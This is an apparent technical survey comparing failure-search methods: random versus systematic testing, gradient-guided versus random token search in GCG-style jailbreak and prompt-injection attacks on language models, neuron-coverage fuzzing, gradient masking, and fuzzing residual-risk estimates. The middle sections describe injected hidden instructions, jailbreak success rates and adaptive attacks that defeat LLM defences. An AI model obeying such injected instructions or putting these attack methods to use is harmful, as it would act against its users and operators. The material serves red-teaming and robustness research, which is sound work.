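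Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculated how slow a systematic tester can be before it becomes less efficient than random testing. They divide a program's inputs into groups in which either every input triggers the same error or none triggers any. A random tester samples from all inputs and often picks one from a group it has already tested. The systematic tester never repeats a group, but takes c times as long per test. No real tool starts with these groups identified, so the analysis compares random testing with an idealized alternative.

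Suppose the testers want to sample from groups that together contain a share x of all inputs. Böhme and Paul showed that random testing gets there first on average if c is greater than about:

1 / (e · x · (1 − x))

Here e is about 2.718. For x = 90%, the limit is 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic tester that takes more than 41 milliseconds per test will be less efficient than random testing, even though it never wastes a test. The limit has to hold for every possible program, so it is higher than some programs need. If all the groups are the same size, the systematic tester is already less efficient at about 26 milliseconds per test.

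Their model also shows how the lead can change during a run. In one example, a program has 1,000 groups of equal size, 15 of which contain errors, and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. The unit of time is one random test:

| Time | Errors found at random | Errors found systematically |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 8.2 | 6 |
| 1,600 | 12 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 13 | 15 |

Random testing slows down because more and more of its draws land in groups it has already tried. Böhme and Paul therefore suggest starting with random testing and switching to systematic testing when random testing becomes less productive. In their simulations, the combination did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better. Driller similarly calls a solver only after AFL has stopped making progress.

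The limit of 41 milliseconds applies to covering most of the inputs, not to finding rare bugs. Covering most of the inputs favours random testing because large groups count for more. With `if (x == 7) crash();`, the inputs form two groups, one of which contains a single input out of 4.3 billion. The first random test almost certainly covers the other group, and with it more than 99.99% of the inputs, but finding the crash takes 4.3 billion random tests on average. The systematic tester needs at most two tests, so it could take two billion times as long over each and still find the crash sooner on average. This is why a slow solver like SAGE can be worth running on software that others have already fuzzed.

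Whether a gradient pays therefore depends on how much it improves each trial, which has to be measured.

### Random swaps in place of gradient-chosen ones

GCG relies on what Cardoso and colleagues call its "operative assumption", that a token's entry in the one-hot gradient predicts how swapping that token in will change the loss. The obvious test is to run GCG twice, once as usual and once with random tokens on the shortlist. Both versions still measure the exact loss of every swap they try and keep the best one.

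Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, compared gradient-guided and random search on 50 examples, each an instruction with accompanying data. They hid a second instruction in the data, telling the model to print "Hacked", and added a 20-token suffix for the search to optimize. Both searches started from the same random suffix and ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step. At each position, the gradient version drew its candidates from the 256 tokens with the best gradient scores, while the random version drew from 256 random tokens.

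For each example, Pandya and colleagues subtracted the random version's best loss from the gradient version's, so a negative number means that the gradient helped. They also repeated the searches up to five times from different starting suffixes and averaged the differences. The three distributions they show, which get narrower as the number of runs increases, have these means:

| Mean difference in best loss | Standard deviation across examples |
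|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.4 |
| −0.1 | 3.5 |
| −0.2 | 2.5 |

On average, the two versions did about equally well. One version often beat the other by a wide margin on an example, but most of the gap disappeared after more runs from new starting points, so a single run can be misleading.

With 50 examples and a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error of the last mean is about 0.35, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.9 to 0.5. A loss lower by 0.9 makes the target about 2.5 times as likely, which would be a modest but real benefit. The experiment therefore rules out a large average advantage for the gradient in this setting, but not a modest one.

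The setting may also be unusually hard. Pandya and colleagues copied it from evaluations of SecAlign and StruQ, two methods of training a model to ignore instructions hidden in data. Models trained with SecAlign had resisted almost every prompt that GCG found. A gradient might be more useful against a model without such training.

Two later experiments make that explanation less likely. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) compared GCG with a plain random local search on Llama-2-7B, a chat model without that kind of defence. The random search randomly swaps tokens in many copies of the current suffix, measures the loss of each copy, and continues from the best. Both methods had a 20-token suffix, 250,000 trials and one final attempt at each request. Random search succeeded in 42 ± 4% of cases and GCG in 45 ± 5%, so the three-point difference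 is well within the uncertainty.

This experiment used a classifier to judge the model's replies, whereas Pandya and colleagues measured the loss. A lower loss doesn't always lead to the desired reply, so a gradient could improve one measure without improving the other. Gradients didn't clearly improve either measure in these two experiments.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested models acting as assistants that could send messages or edit files. An attack succeeded only if the assistant carried out the hidden instruction, which the test software checked by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards. The search optimized 15 tokens before the instruction and 15 after it, with 256 candidates per step for 800 steps. On Qwen3-4B, attacks succeeded about 33% of the time with random candidates and about 25% with gradient-chosen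 ones. At least one of four separate searches succeeded on about 67% of the tasks with random candidates and 50% with gradient-chosen ones.

Hofer and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable, and their comparison, which covered one small model and two of their four groups of tasks, is too limited to show that random candidates are better. They also built their version of GCG on Pandya and colleagues' code, so any flaw in how that code uses the gradient could affect both results. Nurlanov and colleagues' experiment is a useful check because they wrote their random search as a separate method.

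### Why the estimate fails over a long jump

The most likely reason for these results is that token embeddings are too far apart. GCG uses the slope of the loss at one token's embedding to estimate the loss at another's. Pandya and colleagues note that this is sound if the loss is smooth enough, but a slope only describes the loss close to the point where it is computed.

A curve with a single input is enough to show the problem. Let the loss be (x − 1)², and let the search start at x = 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. The first-order estimate for any other x is 1 − 2x:

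| Jump to x = | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | −5 | 4 |

The estimate is almost perfect at 0.1. It correctly ranks 1 ahead of 0.1 but overstates the improvement. At 2, it predicts a large improvement where there is none. It ranks 3 highest, but jumping there quadruples the loss.

Nesterov uses a standard inequality to bound the error. If the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, the estimate for a jump of length d is wrong by at most ½ · L · d². In the example, L is 2 and the error is exactly d². Doubling the length of a jump doubles the predicted improvement but quadruples the possible error, so the error can exceed the predicted improvement when the jump is long enough.

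The inequality also shows how far a searcher can trust the slope. A jump of length d straight downhill has a predicted improvement of s · d, where s is the steepness. This is larger than the possible error only if d is less than 2s/L, which is 2 in the example. A jump at an angle θ to the downhill direction has a predicted improvement of only s · d · cos θ, so the safe distance shrinks to 2s · cos θ / L, which is a tenth as far if cos θ is 0.1.

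FGSM and PGD can keep their steps short enough for the gradient estimate to be reliable, because the searcher chooses how far to move each pixel. GCG swaps tokens, and the vocabulary fixes the distances between them. Its ranking also favours long moves, so its shortlist may contain the tokens for which the estimate is least reliable.

A real loss probably changes direction more often than this curve, which does so only once. If the loss rises and falls several times between two tokens, the slope at the first is almost useless for predicting the loss at the second. Hofer and colleagues suggest something similar, that the loss is too uneven for local slopes to help much. Pandya and colleagues partly attribute the problem to the choice of loss, so a different loss might give more useful gradients for the same model.

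A poor shortlist also does less damage because GCG tests so many swaps. If 1% of all possible swaps would lower the loss, a random set of 512 contains about five of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is only 0.6%. If using the gradient doubled the share in the set to 2%, the set would contain about ten. But GCG makes only one swap per step. If most improvements are small and a few are large, following an exponential distribution, the best of ten is on average only about 28% larger than the best of five.

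The gradient would matter more if good swaps were rare. If only one swap in 10,000 lowered the loss, about 5% of steps would have a good swap among their random candidates. A gradient that made good swaps ten times as common on the shortlist would raise this to 40%. Gradients may therefore be more useful late in a search, when most of the easy improvements are gone, or on a narrow target such as an exact sentence. They may also be more useful when someone can run only a few trials per step, although the gradient then takes up a larger share of the total compute.

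### Evidence that the gradient still helps

The best evidence for gradients comes from Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking of optimizers at equal budgets. PAL, a close relative of GCG, ranked significantly better than a version of itself that used random numbers in place of the gradient. But GCG was not significantly better than that random version of PAL.

Ranks don't show how much lower the loss was. A consistent advantage could produce this ranking and still be too small for Pandya and colleagues to detect with 50 examples. Cardoso and colleagues found that good swaps are somewhat more common among highly rated tokens, which also suggests that the gradient contains some information.

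Part of the problem may be that GCG uses this information badly. Xu and colleagues report that shortlisting tokens by direction first, as TAO-Attack does, raises the success rate and reduces the number of steps, which would be hard to explain if the gradient's direction were pure noise. The result also fits the inequality above, because a swap that lines up well with the downhill direction has a longer safe distance. However, they compared their shortlist with GCG's, not with a random one. If GCG's shortlist is sometimes worse than random, as the results on Qwen3-4B hint, improving on it may only make the search about as good as one with a random shortlist.

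Ciosek and colleagues also included random text in their experiments with predicted gradients. The table shows the share of requests on which each method succeeded:

| Model and set of requests | Random suffix, no search | GCG, exact gradient | GCG, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 5.9% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 8.1% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
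| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

Predicted gradients did far better than random text, but the random text involved no search. Ciosek and colleagues drew one suffix per request and used it unchanged, while both versions of GCG tested many candidates at every step and kept the best. The gap between the first column and the other two therefore shows the value of searching, but is weak evidence about the value of the gradient. Ciosek and colleagues note that this baseline is not GCG with random candidates.

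Predicted gradients are much less accurate than exact ones, yet they did at least as well in all four rows. But in the same researchers' ten-step attacks on embeddings, using predicted gradients cut the success rate sharply, so accuracy was clearly valuable for small, unchecked steps. In GCG, accuracy made no visible difference, either because a rough gradient is good enough to make a shortlist or because the shortlist hardly matters. Running the same experiment with random candidates would help distinguish these explanations.

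For now, gradients seem to give token search a small advantage at best, and most of GCG's success seems to come from testing hundreds of swaps per step. Those tests require only the probabilities that the model assigns to the target text, so an auditor with that grey-box access may do nearly as well at token search as one with the weights, which weakens one part of Casper and colleagues' argument for white-box access. The auditor would still need the weights to attack embeddings.

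## Should the search pursue one failure or cover many behaviours?

GCG and its random counterparts propose token swaps differently, but both lower the same loss, which the searcher has to define before the search begins. A coverage-guided fuzzer works without such a target, keeping any input that makes the program do something new, and the tester examines any crashes it finds. Both kinds of search can use either gradients or random changes.

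### The case for each aim

Someone who knows which failure matters can search for it directly, using the loss to build on very small gains. A search that rewarded new replies would not favour a swap that made "Call it Tortoise" slightly more likely, and there are far too many possible replies for it to reach that one by chance.

Rewarding novelty lets a tester find failures without thinking of them first. For example, NEUZZ found that `readelf` crashes on a file with zero sections, without anyone having to suspect that bug beforehand. A fuzzer's corpus also keeps many different inputs to continue from, which helps when a search that lowers a single number would get stuck because every small change raises it.

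A fuzzer depends on crashes, which are a sign of failure in almost any program. A network that mislabels a photograph still finishes normally and outputs a label, so fuzzing a network requires another rule for recognising failures. A common one is to change the input in a way that shouldn't affect the right answer, then count any change in the network's answer as a failure. With such a rule, even a search for new behaviours relies on a rough description of the failure.

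### From edges to neurons

Ordinary code coverage barely measures how much of a network's behaviour has been tested. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that for most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Every image goes through the same multiplications and additions, so the lines that run don't distinguish one image from another.

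They proposed neuron coverage instead. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input, usually after scaling the outputs in each layer to run from 0 to 1. Here are the scaled outputs of a layer of six neurons for two images:

| Neuron | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.3 |

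With a threshold of 0, image 1 covers B, C, E and F, so coverage is 4/6, or 67%. With a threshold of 0.75, it covers only C, so coverage is 17%. Adding image 2 raises coverage to 83% at the lower threshold and 50% at the higher one. The tester has to choose the threshold, and no value is obviously correct.

Pei and colleagues argued that random test images rarely activate unusual combinations of neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the network mistakes a face with a red nose, such as a clown's, for a car. A tester will miss this error unless the test images happen to include such a face.

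### DeepXplore and TensorFuzz

DeepXplore looks for such inputs with gradients. It starts with several networks that do the same job and an input on which they agree, such as a photograph that two networks both label "car". It then changes the pixels to increase a sum, which in simplified form is:

P₁(car) − P₂(car) + λ · (output of a neuron that no test has activated yet)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to "car", and λ sets how much coverage counts. The first two terms push the networks to disagree. When they do, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the new image. This method misses mistakes that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues included both disagreement and coverage because inputs with high coverage may cause few errors, and a search for disagreement alone may keep finding the same fault.

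DeepXplore tested 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total and found an average of one error per second on a laptop. In one case, darkening a photograph of a road made a steering network turn right, into a guard rail, instead of left. DeepXplore's inputs also had 33.2% higher neuron coverage than the same number of adversarial images.

*TensorFuzz* (2018) describes a fuzzer closer to AFL. It mutates inputs from a saved corpus without using gradients, and keeps those that produce new patterns of activation. Almost every input produces slightly different activations, so the fuzzer counts a pattern as new only if it is far from those of all inputs in the corpus. Suppose the corpus contains one input, with activations (0.2, 0.8), and the minimum distance is 0.5. An input with activations (0.3, 0.8) is only 0.1 away, so the fuzzer discards it. One with (0.9, 0.1) is 0.99 away, so the fuzzer adds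 it to the corpus.

These tools fill in the remaining combinations of aim and method:

| | Lowers a loss for a chosen failure | Rewards new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| With gradients | PGD, GCG | The coverage term in DeepXplore |
| Without gradients | Random token search | AFL, TensorFuzz |

### Does more neuron coverage mean more failures?

DeepXplore raised coverage and disagreement at the same time, so its success doesn't show that coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that coverage probably didn't help. Adversarial examples occur throughout the space that coverage criteria divide into small regions, so a search built to cause errors will find them whether or not it raises coverage.

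Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this directly. They took two gradient attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and added a term that rewards spreading activation evenly over the neurons in a layer. They varied the weight of this term to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, with different levels of coverage, for eight networks. They measured how coverage correlated with the share of images that caused an error.

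Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 possible correlations. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more), and 33 were negative. Most were weak, whether positive or negative. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% at its highest weight. This fall is weaker evidence against the coverage term than it looks, because adding any second goal draws a search away from its first.

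The results on variety are more damaging, since variety is what coverage should provide. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured how evenly a network's answers were spread over the possible labels, and again found few strong positive correlations with coverage (three out of 64). In one test, they started with 30 images of each handwritten digit and raised neuron coverage by about 40%, after which 45% of the network's answers were "8". Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so making images look like an 8 to the network is an easy way to raise coverage.

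Higher coverage also tended to make images less natural. The team found that many driving scenes from DeepXplore and a similar tool had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels. Nobody could tell which way to steer from a white image, so a model's wrong answer on one is not a meaningful failure.

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared the two aims more directly. According to a summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the coverage-guided fuzzer DeepHunter was less effective than PGD, and networks retrained on DeepHunter's inputs did not improve in step with coverage.

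### Replies and newer criteria

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, reply that these experiments use the wrong test of coverage. They point out that a test suite of only rare, difficult cases may find many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves ordinary cases untested. They also object to treating adversarial examples as the only failures that matter, because developers make other mistakes, such as choosing bad training settings.

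To illustrate this, they made 101 copies of a network with planted faults. Ordinary test images exposed 44 of the faults. Images with small adversarial changes that did *not* alter the original network's answer exposed 46, even though they would have scored zero on attack success. The reply is fair on this point, but it doesn't explain why raising coverage made the answers in the digit experiment less varied.

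Other researchers have tried to improve the measure:

- **k-multisection coverage** divides the range of outputs each neuron had in training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. With a range of 0 to 10 and k = 5, an output of 3 covers the section from 2 to 4.
- **Surprise coverage** measures how far an input's activations are from those of the training data. It divides the possible distances into buckets and counts how many the tests fill.
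- **Importance-driven coverage**, from Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, concentrates on the parts of the network that matter most to its function.
- **Neural Coverage (NLC)**, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no threshold. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together.

NLC shows how hard it is to define coverage for continuous values. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, giving a variance of 100. Two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5, lower the variance to 62.5, so the larger test suite has less coverage. Yuan and colleagues ignore tests that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last. On real networks, shuffling the same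 images changed the score by up to 10.42%, and the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

After eight years of work on coverage criteria, their connection to failures is still uncertain. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. They note that coverage-guided generation is based on the assumption that exploring more of a model's behaviour makes finding errors more likely, and they list the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

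In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) compared seven coverage criteria with three ways of choosing seeds on four image datasets, 84 configurations in all. The criteria differed little in the coverage they reached or in how much the resulting images helped when retraining a network, but they differed greatly in running time. A criterion based on an input's distance from its class mean took about two hours on average, while k-multisection coverage took more than 52.

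A tester can therefore reasonably choose the fastest criterion. The results may also be similar because the mutations largely determine them and the criterion has little effect. We can't tell from the 84 configurations, because all used some form of coverage.

The choice of seeds had a clearer effect. With TensorFuzz's method, only 6.99% of the starting images led to a failure, compared with 64.61% with DeepHunter's method and 77.58% with a simple rule that spreads trials more evenly over the seeds. Rewarding new activations evidently doesn't guarantee a broad search, and a tester who wants breadth may get more of it by spreading trials this way.

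Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, pursue both failures and coverage. Their fuzzer picks a gradient step (PGD or FGSM) half the time and a random or boundary-seeking change otherwise. It saves inputs that activate a new neuron or cause an error, and gives an error ten times as much weight as new coverage when choosing what to mutate next. Because it processes many images at once, it tested 34 to 40 times as many inputs per second as a version that handled one at a time, on two of the three benchmarks.

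On the traffic-sign benchmark, the batch version found 75,208 errors and the sequential version 19,229, although both reached 100% neuron coverage. Once every neuron has been active, coverage can no longer guide the fuzzer, so something else must explain the difference. Zhang and Sui attribute it mainly to speed. The error count is also a poor measure of variety. The benchmark has only about 45 starting images, so the batch version found roughly 1,700 errors per image, and many of these are probably close variants of each other.

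*One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two aims most directly. It tests neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network interprets an input and a more explicit procedure reasons about the result. In one task, the network reads the digits in a picture of a Sudoku and the procedure applies the rules. The mutations never changed the correct answer, so any different answer was a failure.

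Every method had the same starting inputs, the same mutations and 256 trials per input. They differed only in how they chose which inputs to mutate further. These are the average shares of trials that produced a failure, over nine combinations of task and system:

| What the search favours | Failures per 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 3.2 |
| Neuron coverage, as in DeepHunter | 3.2 |
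| New activations, as in TensorFuzz | 6.1 |
| Novelty, as Wen and colleagues measure it | 6.6 |
| Closeness to a wrong answer | 15.1 |
| A fixed blend of five signals | 13.9 |
| The same five signals with learned weights | 16.2 |

DeepHunter's feedback did no better than chance on average. TensorFuzz's feedback did almost twice as well as chance, but random choice beat it on four of the nine combinations.

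Closeness to a wrong answer is the highest score among the wrong answers minus the score of the right one. If the right answer scores 2.1 and the best wrong one 1.9, the closeness is −0.2, and the answer changes once it rises above zero. This measure is very similar to branch distance in a program. Closeness alone beat novelty on all nine combinations and did better on average than the fixed blend, which combined it with novelty and three other signals. The learned weights did slightly better still, but they came from additional runs on the same systems, which the other methods didn't have.

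This is strong evidence for pursuing a specific failure when the tester can name one. The search used random mutations and needed only the systems' output scores, so the result is not evidence for using gradients.

A search that aims at failure could find the same one repeatedly. Wen and colleagues checked for this by grouping failures that had the same starting input, the same wrong answer and similar activations. TensorFuzz's 27,940 failures formed 6,210 groups, and the learned blend's 74,506 formed 11,508. The blend's failures were more repetitive, with about 15 groups per 100 failures against TensorFuzz's 22, but it still found nearly twice as many different failures. However, the experiment counted only wrong answers, so a method got no credit for finding a kind of failure that nobody had defined.

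### Why coverage suits code better

A test suite can't reveal a bug in a line of code it never runs, so low coverage identifies specific places a tester hasn't checked. Running the line isn't always enough, because the bug may appear only with particular values. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that, even for code, earlier research had questioned whether suites with higher coverage detect more faults.

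Neurons don't work like this. Consider again the toy network with h₁ = max(0, 2a − b), h₂ = max(0, a + 3b) and score = 4h₁ − 2h₂, which answers "yes" when the score is above zero:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | yes |
| a = 0.93, b = 0.57 | 1.29 | 2.64 | −0.12 | no |

The first input, which the network answers correctly, activates both hidden neurons at a threshold of zero, so it alone gives them full coverage. The second input makes the network fail without activating any new neurons. The failure depends on the balance between the two neurons, which neuron coverage does not measure. A finer measure such as k-multisection coverage might register the change, but it still treats each neuron separately.

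Covering every combination of neurons isn't practical, because n neurons have 2^n patterns of being on or off. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network with one neuron for vehicles and one for stop signs. A single photograph of a vehicle beside a stop sign covers both neurons, but doesn't test the network on a vehicle or a stop sign alone. Programs similarly have too many paths to cover, but many bugs depend on only a few conditions, so covering edges still finds plenty of them.

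Coverage also helps a fuzzer progress towards a crash, but it doesn't help a search of a network in the same way. In the "bad!" example, an input that passes the first check reaches the second, so saving it brings the crash closer. Activating a new neuron doesn't expose a hidden part of the network, since every layer already processes every input. The output scores are usually a better guide to what to mutate next. A tester who wants varied failures can find them without relying on coverage, by spreading trials over many seeds and grouping the failures afterwards.

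## What does it mean when a search finds nothing?

Any of these methods can use up its budget without finding a failure, and what the tester can conclude depends on the method. A failed gradient search may mean only that the gradient was useless. A fuzzing campaign that finds no crashes can support a statistical bound on the chance that the next trial will find one. Only an exact check that runs to the end can prove that no failure exists, and only for the inputs and the version of the system it modelled.

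### A zero slope beside a failing region

Gradient masking is easy to produce in the toy network from the start, which answers "yes" when 4h₁ − 2h₂ is above zero. Multiply its score by 100. No answer changes, and at a = 1 and b = 0.5, lowering a and raising b by just over 0.0625 still turns "yes" into "no". But the score there is now 100 instead of 1, which puts the probability of "yes" so close to 1 that a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds it to exactly 1. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the gap between that probability and 1, so the computed slope is zero:

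| Change to a and b | Score | Computed probability of "yes" | Computed slope of the loss for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 4 | 0.982 | −10.8 |
| 0.07 | −12 | 0.000006 | −600 |

FGSM has no gradient to follow at the starting point, and PGD has one only if a random start lands close to the failing region. Yet the network fails on about one in 13 points drawn at random within 0.1 of the original. Dividing the score by 100 before computing the loss restores the gradient.

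Something similar happens in quantized networks, which store their numbers at low precision to save memory. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) attacked image classifiers whose weights were all −1 or 1. PGD with 20 restarts left one of them with 17.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary network of the same design fell to zero. Images optimized against the ordinary network fooled the binary one more often than images optimized with the binary network's own gradients. When Gupta and Ajanthan rescaled the network's scores, PGD succeeded almost every time.

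If a network also rounds its intermediate values, the slope is zero almost everywhere, because a slightly changed value usually rounds to the same number. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that attackers can get around this by optimizing the input on a full-precision copy of the model.

Masking can also appear in networks that nobody has tried to defend or compress. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell filled bubbles on ballot papers from empty ones. Standard gradient attacks failed on the three convolutional networks because the computed gradients were zero. A loss adapted from Auto-PGD's solved the problem. The binary networks are a counterexample to Mahmood and colleagues' belief that all earlier cases of masking came from defences.

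### Signs of masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* how often masking had misled researchers. They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand attackers who had the model's weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's own design caused the masking. They broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

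Some of these defences processed the image with an operation that has no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one decimal place before classifying the image, so 0.63 becomes 0.6. The attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass, but on the backward pass treats it as if it had returned its input unchanged, using the classifier's slope at 0.6 as the slope for the original pixel. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow over many steps. Against defences that changed the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

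The six broken defences ended with accuracies between 0% and 9%, and the seventh kept 55% on MNIST. The two defences that did not mask their gradients, both forms of adversarial training, kept 47% and 15%, although the limits on the size of the change were different.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that 12 defences for language models failed against attacks adapted to each one. In earlier tests, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences.

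Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient search is failing because of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack that doesn't use the model's gradients does better than one that does.
- Random sampling finds failures where the gradient search finds none.
- The attack still fails on some images when it may change them without limit. It should always succeed then, since it could replace the whole picture.
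- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

Researchers still use these checks. *Keep It Real* (2025) replaced one defence's gradient with random noise and found that the attack worked about as well, which suggests the real gradient contributed little. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with SPSA, which estimates slopes from trials alone. SPSA was weaker on nearly every model, as expected when gradients are sound, but the comparison exposed gradient masking in one type of model.

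The binary networks passed the test with larger changes but failed two of the others, so passing one check does not rule out gradient masking. Random search is also a poor test for masking on tokens, because tokens are so far apart that random swaps can match gradient-chosen ones even without masking.

A model that passes every check may still fail on inputs that a better search would find. A gradient search that finds no failures therefore doesn't prove that the model has none or bound its chance of failure, however many steps the search took.

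### When a fuzzer stops finding anything new

A fuzzer's coverage usually rises quickly, then levels off. The plateau could mean that the fuzzer has reached all the reachable code, or that it is stuck at a condition that few inputs satisfy, with a lot of code behind it. The coverage figure alone can't show which is true, because no method can decide for every piece of code whether any input reaches it (Liyanage,Böhme and colleagues, *Reachable Coverage*, 2023).

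Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a better measure from ecology. A biologist who catches insects in a rainforest wants to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. A tester wants to know how likely the next trial is to show a new behaviour, such as a path through the program that no earlier trial took. The Good-Turing estimator answers both questions with the same formula:

chance of something new ≈ behaviours seen exactly once / number of trials

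If a fuzzer has run 1,000,000 trials and 5 behaviours have appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next trial shows a new behaviour is 5 in a million. Any of the million trials could have come last, and exactly 5 of them would then have shown something new, because no other trial showed the same behaviour.

A crash that no earlier trial produced would count as a new behaviour, so the chance of finding one can't be higher than the chance of finding something new. A campaign without crashes therefore gives an estimated upper bound on the remaining risk, but only for a single trial. At a 5 in a million chance of finding something new, the fuzzer should do so about every 200,000 trials, which takes less than four minutes at 890 trials per second.

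Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, without finding a crash:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | About 5,100 |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance of a new path on the next trial | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |

The number of paths found barely changed in the second 12 hours, but the estimated chance of finding another fell by a factor of nine. This estimate is a much better basis for deciding when to stop than the time since the last discovery, which can vary by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

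A related formula estimates how many paths have not yet been found by squaring the number seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice. At 12 hours this gives 447² / 140, or about 1,430 missing paths and a total of about 6,370. At 24 hours the estimated total is only about 5,200, yet AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. Estimates of what remains are evidently less reliable than the falling chance of a discovery might suggest.

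### What the fuzzing estimate leaves out

The estimate applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, at the rates it generates them. Consider `if (x == 7) crash();` again, with x drawn at random. After a million trials, the fuzzer has almost certainly seen one behaviour a million times and none exactly once, so the formula gives zero. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, would use a count of 1 instead of 0 and estimate 1 in a million. That is a valid upper bound, since the true chance is 1 in 4.3 billion. But an attacker with a solver would find the crash immediately. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's.

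Counting edges instead of whole paths creates another problem, because one trial can cover many new edges at once. In an example from Lee and Böhme, the hundredth trial enters a rarely used part of a program and raises the number of edges seen once from 4 to 1,021. The formula then gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the trials that contain at least one edge seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03.

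In tests on eight real programs with AFL++'s coverage feedback turned off, the new method's median error was a fifth of the old one's. In a separate test on four programs with known bugs, the new method still overstated the risk of a crash by roughly 40 to 350 times, compared with about 120 to 3,600 times for the old method. Overestimating the risk wastes computing time but doesn't create false confidence.

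Coverage feedback makes the estimates much less reliable. The formula assumes that the chance of each behaviour stays the same, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes those chances whenever it saves an input. In Böhme's campaign, statement coverage was 70.5% after ten minutes and was forecast to reach 71.7% five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%. When Lee and Böhme turned feedback back on, one existing estimator's values for the chance of a discovery were at least 100 times too low on every program, while their own estimator's were about 33 times too high on average.

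One proposed remedy is to wait until the number of behaviours seen once has fallen to the number seen twice, when feedback should have little left to add. Böhme's campaign had not reached that point after 24 hours, when it had seen 95 behaviours once and 42 twice. This is consistent with the low estimate of the total at that time. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out an experiment to test the rule and describes finding the ceiling on coverage as an open problem. For now, the bound is well supported for random fuzzing but only approximate for most fuzzers in use.

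### When a solver reports that no input exists

Suppose a path requires x > 10, y == 2 * x and x + y < 30. With ordinary whole numbers, x is at least 11 and x + y equals 3x, so x + y is at least 33, which contradicts the third condition. A solver reports that the path constraint is unsatisfiable. This proves that no input takes the path, which no number of failed trials could do.

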